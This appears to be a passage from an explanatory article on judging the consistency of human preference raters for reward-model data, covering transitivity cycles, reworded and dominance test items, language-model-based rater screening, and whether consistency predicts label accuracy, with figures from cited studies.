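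The difference shows up in practice, at least for AI judges. Pokharel and colleagues had three language models decide which of two homeless households or emergency patients should come first, using four datasets. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four. A Qwen model's rankings were the most stable from run to run on all four, but it had the most cycles on three of them. Pokharel and colleagues recommend measuring both cycles and stability, which makes sense for people as well.

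Unlike repeats that keep the answers on the same sides, cycles can reveal a rater who always picks the left-hand answer. If the developer assigns sides at random, that rater forms cycles as often as a coin flipper. Cycles can't reveal a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater never forms any.

### Why many datasets cannot be tested

A cycle requires one rater to judge all three pairs among three answers to the same request. Many preference datasets have only two answers per request, so they cannot contain a cycle, however many pairs each rater judges. For example, a rater may have preferred one explanation of photosynthesis to another and one wedding toast to another, but these choices cannot violate transitivity because they have no answer in common.

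More answers per request help only if the same rater judges enough of the pairs. If each pair has a 40 percent chance of reaching a given rater, she will judge all three pairs in only 6.4 percent of triples (0.4³). Pokharel and colleagues show that the cycle rate among these complete triples is still an unbiased estimate if the pairs were drawn at random, but there may be few such triples.

Some ways of collecting preferences make cycles impossible. If a rater ranks nine answers from best to worst, a developer can turn her ranking into 36 pairwise labels, which contain 84 triples. None of these triples can be a cycle, because a ranking is always transitive, even if the rater was torn about half of the pairs or ordered the bottom six at random. Scores like those in PRISM also rule out cycles, since three numbers can always be put in order. Amidei also suggests software that skips A against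 C once the rater has preferred A to B and B to C. This saves work, but the developer then has to assume transitivity instead of testing it.

To look for cycles, a developer needs at least three answers per request and one rater to judge all the pairs, with other work in between. A rater who sees the three pairs in a row can remember her first two choices and make the third one fit. Using triples reduces the variety of requests, since 1,000 labels cover 1,000 requests at one pair each but only 333 at three pairs each. A compromise is to use triples for a fifth of the work, which gives 66 triples per 1,000 labels. If the true cycle rate is 15 percent, the standard error is then 4.4 points, which is usually precise enough to identify a rater who chooses at random but not to set individual weights.

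### What researchers have found with human raters

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers which of two documents was more relevant to a web search. The study used 12 searches with 12 documents each, so every search had 66 pairs and 220 triples. Workers' judgments were transitive in 96 percent of the triples when they had to choose one document, but in only 75 percent when they could call the two equivalent.

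The 96 percent figure describes groups of workers rather than individuals. Hui and Berberich collected at least three judgments for each pair and combined them by a weighted majority vote, because hardly any worker had judged enough complete triples. Voting removes many individual slips. Under Bradley–Terry, if three raters each prefer the better of two neighboring answers 70 percent of the time, their majority vote has a cycle in about 8 percent of triples, compared with 15 percent for a single rater. Hui and Berberich also screened out workers who failed test questions, and they chose documents from three levels of relevance, which made many of the pairs easy to judge.

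Majority voting can also produce a cycle when no individual rater's preferences contain one. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Checking majority labels for cycles therefore doesn't show whether any individual rater was inconsistent.

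The fall to 75 percent came almost entirely from ties. Of the triples without a tie, 98 percent were transitive, compared with 90 percent of those with one tie and 32 percent of those with two or more. If A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires that A also tie with C. But a rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C and still notice that A is better than C, because small differences add up. It would be unfair to penalize raters for this limit on what they can perceive. The 1940 arithmetic also doesn't hold when ties are allowed. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), four options can produce at most two inconsistent triples without ties but four with them.

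For individual raters, the best figure comes from an older study by Carterette and co-authors, cited by Hui and Berberich. Six trained judges compared search results without ties, and 99 percent of their triples were transitive, with no judge below 98 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, a 1 percent cycle rate among neighboring answers would mean preferring the better neighbor about 93 percent of the time. People can evidently be very transitive when they are trained and the question is fairly definite. It is unclear whether they would be equally transitive when judging which chatbot answer is better overall. The six judges' scores were also too similar to give much basis for weighting them differently.

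Researchers in Taiwan went furthest in using transitivity to screen raters. *A crowdsourceable QoE evaluation framework for multimedia content* (2009) proposed having internet users judge the quality of sound and video, with a check on each participant's answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe the check in *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*. Each participant heard or watched six versions of a clip, such as a song at six levels of compression, and compared all 15 pairs. The researchers calculated a transitivity satisfaction rate for each run and discarded every run that scored 0.75 or lower.

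This rate seems to be calculated differently from the share of transitive triples. The transitivity rule applies once in an ordinary triple, where it holds, but three times in a cycle, where it fails each time. If the rate counts every application, a coin flipper scores about 0.5, which fits the 0.4 to 0.5 that Wu and colleagues found for most untrustworthy runs. On this reading, the 0.75 cutoff corresponds to cycles in 10 percent of triples, or two of the 20. Under Bradley–Terry, a careful participant who prefers the better of two neighboring versions 70 percent of the time would average about 1.5 cycles, so she could easily be disqualified by chance.

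To choose the cutoff, Wu and colleagues first classified a run as untrustworthy if it contradicted the consensus on any of the five easiest pairs or if the participant rushed the last two judgments. A cutoff of 0.75 accepted 97 percent of the trustworthy runs and 14 percent of the others. This is good evidence that cycles are related to carelessness, but the classification partly depends on agreement with others. That does little harm for audio compression, where nearly everyone prefers the cleaner sound. With chatbot answers, the same procedure could wrongly label a dissenting rater untrustworthy in the data used to set the cutoff, even if her judgments contained no cycles.

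The screening also rejected more runs when the task was harder, 54 percent of those comparing ways to hide transmission errors against 27 percent of those comparing video formats. In the error task, 69 percent of laboratory runs passed, compared with about 35 percent of online runs. Wu and colleagues think the differences were hard to see and the laboratory participants had learned to see them, since they made 138 comparisons each on average while online participants made 26. Many of the rejected online participants may have been trying as hard as the laboratory participants.

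In *Quadrant of Euphoria*, Chen, Chang and colleagues also tied payment to the test, paying online participants only for runs that scored at least 0.8. They argue that participants can pass only by answering honestly or by being consistently wrong, and they dismiss the second possibility. That is reasonable for sound quality, since a participant has to listen carefully even to pick the worse version every time. The argument does not carry over to chatbot answers, because a rater could pass by always picking the longer answer without reading either one.

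*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long, chatbot-style answers to questions, but the cycle rates it reports are for AI judges: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. These rates exclude some triples in which no cycle was possible, so the chance level is above 25 percent.

Most of the human labels in that dataset could not form cycles. They come largely from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. If A was posted later and scored higher than B, and B was posted later and scored higher than C, then the same must be true of A and C. Each label also reflects the votes of a crowd rather than the choice of one rater. For both reasons, these labels are not evidence that people are more transitive than AI judges.

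### Cycles that a rater might defend

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of three imaginary marriage partners. One was the most intelligent, one the best looking and one the richest, and each beat a different rival on two of these three qualities. A student who always chose the partner with more advantages would therefore form a cycle, and 17 students formed that cycle. A rater who compares answers by counting advantages in accuracy, clarity and tone could also form a cycle, even though she applies a simple rule carefully and would repeat every choice.

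The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles in another way in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles in which each step slightly raised the chance of winning and lowered the prize. When people compared neighboring gambles, the chances looked almost the same, so they tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the one they were more likely to win. Most of the eight people he studied closely showed this pattern over many repetitions, although he had picked them because they had leaned that way in a preliminary test. Similarly, a rater comparing chatbot answers that get gradually longer and more detailed may prefer the extra detail at each step, yet prefer the shortest answer to the longest.

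Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober replied in 2011 that such patterns do not require anyone to hold cyclic preferences. Imagine a rater whose ranking is A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B the rest. At any moment she is transitive. Over many repetitions, though, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, which looks like a stable cycle. Only a stronger pattern would rule out this explanation. If a person always has some ranking in mind, however often it changes, then

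$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". The rater in this example is exactly at the upper limit. Someone who went around the circle with 90 percent reliability would reach 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce. When Regenwetter and his co-authors ran new experiments with gambles like Tversky's, nearly everyone's choices stayed within the limits, allowing for sampling error.

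This is a strong argument against treating every cycle as a sign of irrationality, but it does not justify consistency scores. On this account, people's preferences change from one occasion to the next, so a careful rater can still produce a cycle. A developer can therefore learn very little about the cause of a cycle from one instance in one triple. Testing the limits would require many repeats of all three pairs. At the 20 repeats per pair used in these experiments, each rater would have to give 60 labels for a single triple.

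The direction of the cycles is a clue that is easier to get. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are equally likely for any triple, whatever the scores. If slips alone had caused the cycles among May's students, about half should have run each way, but practically all ran the same way. A developer could therefore pool raters who judged the same triple and check whether their cycles mostly run the same way. If they do, the likely cause is something about the answers rather than inattention. The check cannot rule out changing preferences, however. If the ranking used by the rater with three rankings changed independently between comparisons, she would form one cycle 8 times in 27 and its reverse only 1 time in 27.

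Strength of preference also helps measure transitivity. If A is better than B by two points and B is better than C by one, A should be better than C by three. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops tests of whether average differences add up this way. In simulations, these tests detected real cyclic patterns substantially better than a test based on the 1940 count. They also found such patterns in professional basketball, where certain teams persistently beat each other in a circle. Because the tests detect structure that remains after random errors average out, they are suited to finding triples of items that tend to produce cycles, not to scoring how careful a single rater is.

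When raters have a systematic cycle among three answers, with each answer winning once, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal, so the reward model learns to treat the answers as equally good. This loses the raters' preferences, but it is a fairly mild error. Downweighting those raters everywhere because of cycles on a few difficult triples would also lose information from pairs where their preferences were clear.

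## Measuring coherence across related questions

A developer can check whether a rater's answers to different questions fit together even without repeated pairs or triples. The developer can reword a question, offer a choice that ought to be obvious, or try to predict some of the rater's labels from the others. Each test depends on someone else's view of how the answers should fit together, so a rater with an unusual but consistent view can fail all of them. Logic alone can sometimes show that answers are inconsistent, as when a forecaster's probabilities for rain and no rain don't add up to 100 percent, but it rarely can for preferences between chatbot answers.

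### Asking the same thing in different words

A framing pair is one question in two wordings. The rater answers both versions, some time apart, and a large difference between her answers counts against her. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is helpful and whether it assists the user effectively. They reject a pair that asks whether a response is accurate and whether it is accurate and complete, because the second version adds a requirement. They accept a pair that asks how harmful a prompt is and how dangerous it is, which is debatable, since a cruel joke can be harmful without being dangerous.

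With preference labels, the designer should reword the request or the instructions but not the two answers, because a rater may have good reason to like a reworded answer less.

To score individual raters, the developer has to show each of them both versions of a reworded item. The mid-priced protocol that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewords 10 to 15 percent of the items but normally shows each rater only one version. Comparing the two groups then shows which items are sensitive to wording, but it doesn't measure any one rater's consistency. They estimate that writing 1,000 pairs takes two to four hours of skilled work. That is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which leaves no time to check that the two versions are equivalent.

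They tested the idea on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The dataset had no purpose-built framing pairs, so they used software to find requests with similar meanings that the same people had scored. This gave 7 pairs and 673 observations, each consisting of one rater's two scores for one pair. A single researcher decided that three of the pairs were equivalent and that in each of the other four, one request was more harmful. For the equivalent pairs, the two scores were at most 15 points apart in 70.8 percent of observations, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5 percent, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 percent.

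| Equivalent pair | Raters | Mean score, version A | Mean score, version B | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs pair is a weak test because its two versions make different requests. One asks which degrees senior executives usually hold, and the other asks where the current chief executive studied. Raters gave them similar scores because both are harmless. Without this pair, the share of large differences rises to 23 percent.

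In the reactor pair, by contrast, the average score dropped by 15 points. If the wording had only made individual raters waver, their rises and falls should have roughly cancelled out. Version A mentions ignoring alarms and increasing reactivity rapidly, while version B asks for a plan to maximize power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering until it mentions suppressing the automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests identical and attribute the difference to surface wording. Even if they are right, many raters shifted in the same direction, so a developer can learn more from the difference about the pair than about how careful any one rater was.

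The app pair shows how hard it is to judge equivalence. Version A asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and version B asks for detailed steps. The researcher judging the pairs treated these as equivalent, but decided in a pair about self-injury that a stated wish to avoid the risks made one request less harmful. A rater needed that principle to pass the self-injury pair, but could fail the app pair if she applied it there too.

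Large differences can also occur when the wording has no effect. Suppose a rater has a stable view of a request, but each score she gives varies randomly around it with a standard deviation of 15 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 21 points and exceeds 30 points about 16 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate Ghafouri and colleagues found. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they could not measure this random variation. A developer who uses framing pairs should therefore also repeat some items word for word, and attribute to wording only the amount by which inconsistency on the reworded items exceeds inconsistency on the exact repeats.

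### Offering a choice with an obvious answer

To study what patients want, health economists often use discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between invented options. Many include a dominance test, which people fail if they choose an option that is worse than the other in every respect.

Tervonen, Whichello and colleagues (2023), in *Treatment preferences of adults and adolescents with alopecia areata*, tested the consistency of answers in a survey of people with this disease, which causes hair loss. Participants made 12 ordinary choices between treatments with different chances of regrowing hair and different risks of infection, cancer and blood clots. The 13th choice repeated the first. The 14th was a dominance test, which offered one treatment with high benefits and low risks and another with low benefits and high risks. Eleven percent of adults and 4 percent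 of adolescents failed the dominance test, while 22 percent of each group changed their answer to the repeated choice. Repeated questions seem to be harder to pass in general. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, gathered test results from 55 datasets and found that participants failed stability tests, which repeat a question, most often.

Even people who are paying attention can be expected to fail sometimes. Most analyses of these surveys use a model with the same form as Bradley–Terry, in which an option that scores 2.2 higher than another still loses 10 percent of the time. In the hair-loss survey, the model predicted that 28 percent of adults and 12 percent of adolescents would fail, far more than did. Tervonen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants understood the options. It also suggests that the model overestimates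 how often people make mistakes on easy choices, perhaps because they err less when they don't have to trade one thing against another.

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 health surveys published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. The failure rates they could obtain ranged from 0 to 21 percent. Only one was above 10 percent, and in that survey neither option was better in every respect. They compared the observed and predicted failure rates for 14 of the tests. The observed rate was lower in seven, about the same in five, and higher in two. Rates in other surveys were similar or higher. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* (2012), 3 to 8 percent of students failed, depending on their profession. In the pilot for *Incentivizing Rural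 Work Preferences Among Specialist Physicians* (2024), 12 of 42 physicians failed.

A dominance test depends on the designer's view of which option is better. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, had people think aloud while making their choices and found that some who failed the tests had reasoned sensibly. Some participants, for example, assumed that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality, while the designer had meant cost as a drawback. In MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, 34 of 201 participants failed at least one check of this general kind. When the researchers asked why, around 40 percent gave reasons other than ignoring part of the question or taking a shortcut.

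Asking people for their reasons can also expose simple mistakes. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* (2008), 8 of 274 people chose the worse option. One picked the more expensive program and explained that it "costs less". His explanation shows that he agreed with the designer that a lower cost was better, but had misread the question.

A dominance test measures a rater's internal consistency, rather than her agreement with the designer, only if she shares the designer's view of what counts as better on each quality. A rater who wants low costs but picks the more expensive option has contradicted herself, while one who takes a high price as a sign of quality only disagrees with the designer. The developer can find out which view a rater holds by asking her beforehand or checking her other choices.

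For chatbot answers, the easiest way to build a dominance test is to take a good answer and damage it. A designer could change the oven temperature in a recipe from 180 degrees to 18 and leave the rest unchanged. Cutting a paragraph would be a mistake, because a rater who dislikes padding might sincerely prefer the shorter version. Putting the error in the longer of two answers also catches raters who always pick the longer one. Repeated questions and checks for cyclic preferences miss these raters.

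One dominance test per rater is not enough, since a rater who flips a coin passes it half the time, but she passes five in a row only 3 percent of the time. Finer distinctions take many more tests. If raters always pass when they are careful and guess when they are not, a rater who is careful on 95 percent of pairs passes 97.5 percent of the tests, and one who is careful on 80 percent passes 90 percent. Telling them apart with a 5 percent risk of error each way takes about 100 tests, the same number as with repeated questions when raters never waver. Unlike repeats, dominance tests measure a rater's care without penalizing her for wavering on close calls. But their labels add little to the reward model's training, because the developer already knew which answer was better.

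The four remaining pairs in PluriHarms are effectively dominance tests, because the researcher had decided which request was more harmful. In 7.9 percent of the 392 observations, raters scored the supposedly less harmful request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues say that no coherent set of values could produce this, and carelessness seems likely.

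But the average scores on three of the four pairs differed by only 5 or 6 points, which is too little for a good dominance test. The self-injury pair had the most failures, 11.2 percent, and random variation of 12 points per score would be enough to produce them. Some of those raters may also have had a reason for their scores. A rater who thinks people volunteer their good intentions to trick chatbots would consistently score the request as more harmful when it came with an assurance about avoiding risks.

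### Predicting a rater's labels from her other labels

Predictability tests require no special questions. They assume that a rater who judges by a steady principle leaves a pattern in her labels, so some of her labels should predict the rest.

Market researchers use a simple version called root likelihood. They fit a statistical model to everyone's choices, look up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each choice that a person actually made, and take the geometric mean over her $n$ choices:

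$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, compared root likelihood with repeats and dominance tests in four new surveys. Root likelihood identified bad responses considerably better in all but one scenario, and they call the other two tests unreliable for screening. The comparison may favor root likelihood somewhat, because their benchmark was itself a statistical model of people's choices.

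A dissenting rater's score depends on whether the model allows for individual tastes. Suppose the model has learned only that people choose the longer answer 73 percent of the time. A rater who always chooses the longer answer scores 0.73, a coin flipper scores 0.44 (the square root of 0.73 × 0.27), and a dissenter who always chooses the shorter answer scores 0.27. The dissenter ranks below the coin flipper, as she would under majority voting. If the model instead learns each rater's own taste, her score approaches 1. However, models that do this usually pull their estimates toward the average when a rater has made few choices, which lowers her score.

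Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, replaced the statistical model with a language model. They wanted to screen raters of offensive speech without removing minority views. Their method has two steps:

1. For each rater, they randomly drew 10 of her labels and put them, along with the comments, into a prompt for Mistral-7B-instruct, a small language model. The prompt asked the model to guess how she would label her remaining comments. If the guesses were too inaccurate, they removed the rater.
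2. They combined the labels of the remaining raters separately for Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The same language model then had to predict each group's labels for new comments, this time from 15 examples.

They measured accuracy by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's "offensive" labels that matched the rater's with the share of the rater's "offensive" labels that the model reproduced. They tried several cutoffs and mainly used 0.45.

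One dataset was a sample of 20,000 comments from Toxicity Ratings, a collection from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The other was VOICED, which has 2,338 YouTube comments about American cable news and 726 raters. At the 0.45 cutoff, the method kept about 70 percent of the raters in Toxicity Ratings and 55 percent in VOICED. In nearly every case, the model then predicted the groups' labels better than it had with all raters. Stricter cutoffs brought little further gain.

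Dutta and colleagues compared this with CrowdTruth, which scores raters mainly by how well they agree with others. The table gives the F1 scores for predicting each group's labels after either method removed raters.

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
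| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE did better in every group, by about 0.03 in Toxicity Ratings and by 0.10 to 0.17 in VOICED. These gains are weaker evidence than they look because the same language model screened the raters and scored the result. Removing everyone whose ratings it predicted poorly would raise its later scores even if all of those raters had been careful. Removing raters also changes the group labels that the model has to predict. A fair comparison would use a measure that doesn't depend on the screening model.

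The choice of language model seems to matter less. Dutta and colleagues repeated the screening with Llama and GPT models, each time flagging the less predictable half of the raters. They measured overlap as the number of raters both models flagged, divided by the number at least one flagged. The overlap was 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.33 expected by chance. But the models were trained on similar text, so their predictions may be poor for the same unusual people.

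The overlap with CrowdTruth is more surprising because it is smaller than chance would produce. In VOICED, CrowdTruth flagged 341 raters and ARTICLE flagged 362. Two unrelated methods would have shared about 170, but these shared only 104. The raters whom the language model could not predict were therefore more likely than others to agree with their fellow raters. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the methods measure slightly different aspects of quality, but an overlap this far below chance indicates a larger difference.

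The way F1 works may partly explain this. Suppose a tolerant rater finds only one of ten test comments offensive, and the model misses that one but gets the other nine right. If F1 is calculated for offensive comments, as is usual, she scores 0 and is removed. Another rater finds five of the ten offensive, and the model labels all ten offensive. The model is right only half the time, yet this rater scores 0.67 and is kept. Tolerant raters would also agree with the majority if most people found most comments harmless.

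Individual scores are noisy too. Raters in the Toxicity Ratings sample had labeled about 20 comments each, which left 10 for the test. If the model can predict a rater's labels 70 percent of the time, it will get five or fewer right in 15 percent of tests. If a rater chooses each label by flipping a coin, the model will get at least six right in 38 percent of tests. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable for raters with few labels.

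Dutta and colleagues' examples of inconsistent raters may not all show carelessness. One rater marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and a crude sexual joke as acceptable, which looks like carelessness. Another rated two comments that both opposed government control of abortion. She marked the one that called the protests ridiculous as offensive and the one that insulted the religious right as acceptable. The researchers count this as inconsistent because the comments take the same position, but a supporter of the protests might well be offended by the first comment and enjoy the second.

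In the preprint, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) described a rater who finds an attack on an ethnic group offensive but accepts a sharper attack on the same group, and they took this as proof of inconsistency. They seem to have had doubts about this, because they wrote in the published version that her responses "could be self-consistent". Ghafouri and colleagues face a similar difficulty. Their ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme with how much they vary across random prompts, so somebody has to decide which prompts belong to a theme.

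A language model's existing expectations also let it guess a conventional rater's labels without any examples, but it has to learn an unconventional rater's rule from ten. It could not learn the rule of the rater who distrusts stated good intentions if none of the ten requests stated any. It is more likely to learn the rule of the dissenting rater who always prefers short answers, because every pair illustrates it, but the same is true of a careless rater who always picks the longer answer.

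A developer could correct for the model's expectations by predicting each of a rater's labels twice, once with her own examples and once with examples from other raters. The improvement in accuracy from using her own examples measures how much they help predict her other labels, whether or not her views are common. The developer would need enough labels to measure the improvement, and probably more than ten examples. The method would still miss any rule that the model cannot detect, so the developer should ask a rater with a low score to explain a few of her choices before concluding that she has no rule.

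## Do more consistent raters give better labels?

More consistent raters do not necessarily give better labels. A rater who often contradicts herself must be wrong part of the time, because two opposite choices about the same comparison cannot both be right. But someone who never contradicts herself may be right every time or wrong every time. Whether consistent raters are better in practice depends on how much of raters' error comes from random slips, which repeating a comparison can reveal, and how much comes from steady mistakes, which it cannot.

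### The limit from test theory

In test theory, the branch of psychology that studies measurement, the reliability of a measure is the correlation between its results on two occasions. Its correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability:

$$|r_{XY}| \le \sqrt{r_{XX}}$$

Here $r_{XX}$ is the reliability of X, and $r_{XY}$ is X's correlation with another variable Y, such as the truth. The random error in X is uncorrelated with Y, so it can only weaken the correlation. A measure with a reliability of 0.36 can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.6 with the truth.

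For preference labels, it is easier to think about the share of correct choices. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and a rater picks it with probability $p$, which may differ from pair to pair. If her two judgments of a pair are independent, she repeats her choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. It follows that a rater with a repeat-agreement of $A$ has a share of correct labels $Q$ somewhere in the range

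$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{2A-1}}{2} \;\le\; Q \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The participants in the memory study repeated 68 percent of their choices, which would put their share of correct labels between 20 and 80 percent. The range widens to 5 to 95 percent at 90 percent repeat-agreement, and to 0 to 100 percent at perfect repeat-agreement. Repeat-agreement determines the share of correct labels only for the coin flipper, whose labels are right half the time.

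A rater reaches the upper limit if she has the same chance of being right on every pair and that chance is above one half. All her mistakes are then random slips. If every rater were like this, ranking them by repeat-agreement would also rank them by accuracy. A rater with firm but wrong opinions about some pairs falls below the limit, and repeating the pairs cannot show by how much.

The square-root rule also applies to consistency scores. In the earlier example, where true repeat rates varied between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points around 90 percent, scores from 20 repeats had a reliability of about 0.36. Even if true consistency determined label quality completely, those scores would correlate with quality at only about 0.6. With 220 repeats, the correlation would be 0.93. A weak link between consistency and quality in a study may therefore just reflect too few repeats.

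The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that experts must give the same judgment when they see the same case again, though this alone doesn't make someone an expert. He also expected experts to agree with each other, which is reasonable for doctors reading tissue slides but would disqualify a preference rater who disagrees with the others.

The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, which the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau developed from an idea of the statistician William Cochran, requires raters to tell different answers apart as well as to score the same answer consistently. It divides the variance of a rater's average scores for different answers by the variance of her repeated scores for the same answer. If the standard deviations are 20 points and 10 points, the index is 400/100, or 4. A rater who gives every answer a 50 does badly on the index because she tells no answers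 apart, even though she is perfectly consistent. But a rater who scores answers by their length would still get an excellent score.

### Forecasters whose probabilities fit together

Questions with known answers allow a direct test of whether consistent people are more accurate. Much of this research uses probabilities, where logic determines which answers are consistent. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon and 0.2 that Buzz Aldrin was. She should then give 0.9 to the claim that it was one of the two. If she says 0.6, the nearest consistent set of probabilities is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. Her incoherence is the distance between the two sets, which is 0.17.

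*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) used such distances to give coherent forecasters more weight. According to *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel et al., 2023), this made group forecasts about sports and the economy more accurate. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski et al., 2013) reported that correcting people's probabilities and then weighting by coherence improved on a simple average by up to 30 percent.

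In Karvetski's experiments, 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as the moon landing. One group judged the four statements on a topic in a row. The other judged one statement from every topic before returning to the first, so at least 59 other questions separated related statements.

Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the data to isolate the effect of weighting. They first corrected everyone's probabilities so that they added up, then compared weighted with equal-weighted averages in simulated groups of up to 100 people. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4 percent. This was the best result among hundreds of combinations of group size and weighting rule, so a developer who had to choose a rule in advance should expect a smaller reduction. But weighting helped very reliably. In the spaced version, it beat the equal-weighted average in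 all 1,000 simulations once groups had 11 members.

Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart, even though people find it harder to be coherent that way. According to Collins and colleagues, this is because spacing makes coherence a better sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1 whenever the questions come up, and these answers add up because they are true. If she doesn't know, she can still make her numbers add up when the statements appear together, but she will have trouble when they appear an hour apart.

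In the comparison that matters most for weighting raters, Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer to a question either by her coherence on that question or by her average coherence on the other 59. The second method produced much smaller gains when related statements were spaced apart and almost none when they were together, perhaps because a student who knows about one topic, such as the moon landing, may know nothing about another, such as rivers.

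A developer who scores a rater on some repeated pairs and applies that score to all the rater's labels is using the second method, so the 21.4 percent is weak evidence of what the developer would gain.

Weighting people by their coherence on one set of judgments worked better for another set when every question needed the same skill. Collins and colleagues also used data from 2,858 people who worked out probabilities about two imaginary species of turtle from statistics they were given. The correct answers followed from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, so a person who could apply it to one question could probably apply it to the next. Weighting by coherence on the same judgments reduced error by up to 38.0 percent. Weighting by coherence on the other set was much less effective but still usually helped.

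Four participants in this experiment answered 0.50 to every question. Their answers satisfied the theorem perfectly but showed no knowledge, and their average error was about 0.25. Steep weighting gives nearly all the influence to the people with the best coherence scores, including participants like these. With the steepest weighting, increasing the group from 25 people to 100 made estimates less accurate on one version of the task, because the larger group was more likely to include one of the four.

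Studies that correlate coherence with accuracy across people have had mixed results. Collins and colleagues mention several from the 1980s and 1990s that found no consistent relationship, but consider those studies too small to rule one out. In a conference poster, Ho (2020) reported a correlation of −0.41 between coherence and forecasting error among 243 members of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. This was stronger than the correlations for numeracy or for resisting tempting wrong answers. Even so, coherence accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

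### Answers that people repeat

Repeated answers can indicate accuracy in the same way. Collins and colleagues cite Miller and Steyvers (2017), who used people's consistency across repeated answers to make group answers more accurate. They suggest that repeating an answer is a sign of certainty and expertise on factual questions, and of applying the right rule on statistical ones.

As with coherence, a repeated judgment is better evidence about that pair than about the rater's other labels. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 80 percent of the time on every pair. She picks the same answer twice on 68 percent of pairs, and on those pairs she is right 94 percent of the time (0.64/0.68). On the other 32 percent, her two labels cancel out. A developer could collect every label twice and keep only the choices that raters repeat, but this would double the cost and discard most close calls.

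The pairs themselves also affect consistency. Litvinova and co-authors (2022) found that medical specialists who read the same images twice were less likely to contradict themselves on images their colleagues agreed about.

### Experts and novices

Several studies of people who label text are relevant here, but none compares each rater's own consistency with the correctness of their labels.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared ten psychologists and communication experts with fifteen novices, who were teenagers, parents or teachers. Both groups were asked to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

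The researchers measured repeat-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They gave partial credit for overlapping sets of techniques. The experts averaged 0.514 and the novices 0.394. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just due to chance in who took part. But the novices varied a lot. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen novice would be more consistent than a randomly chosen expert about one time in five. A developer who used consistency to find the experts would therefore misclassify many raters.

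The study also had no correct labels to compare against, so it cannot show that the experts' labels were better. The experts, who were people with relevant occupations, agreed with each other more than the novices did (0.383 compared with 0.290 in the first round), but this may be because people who share a profession also share its conventions.

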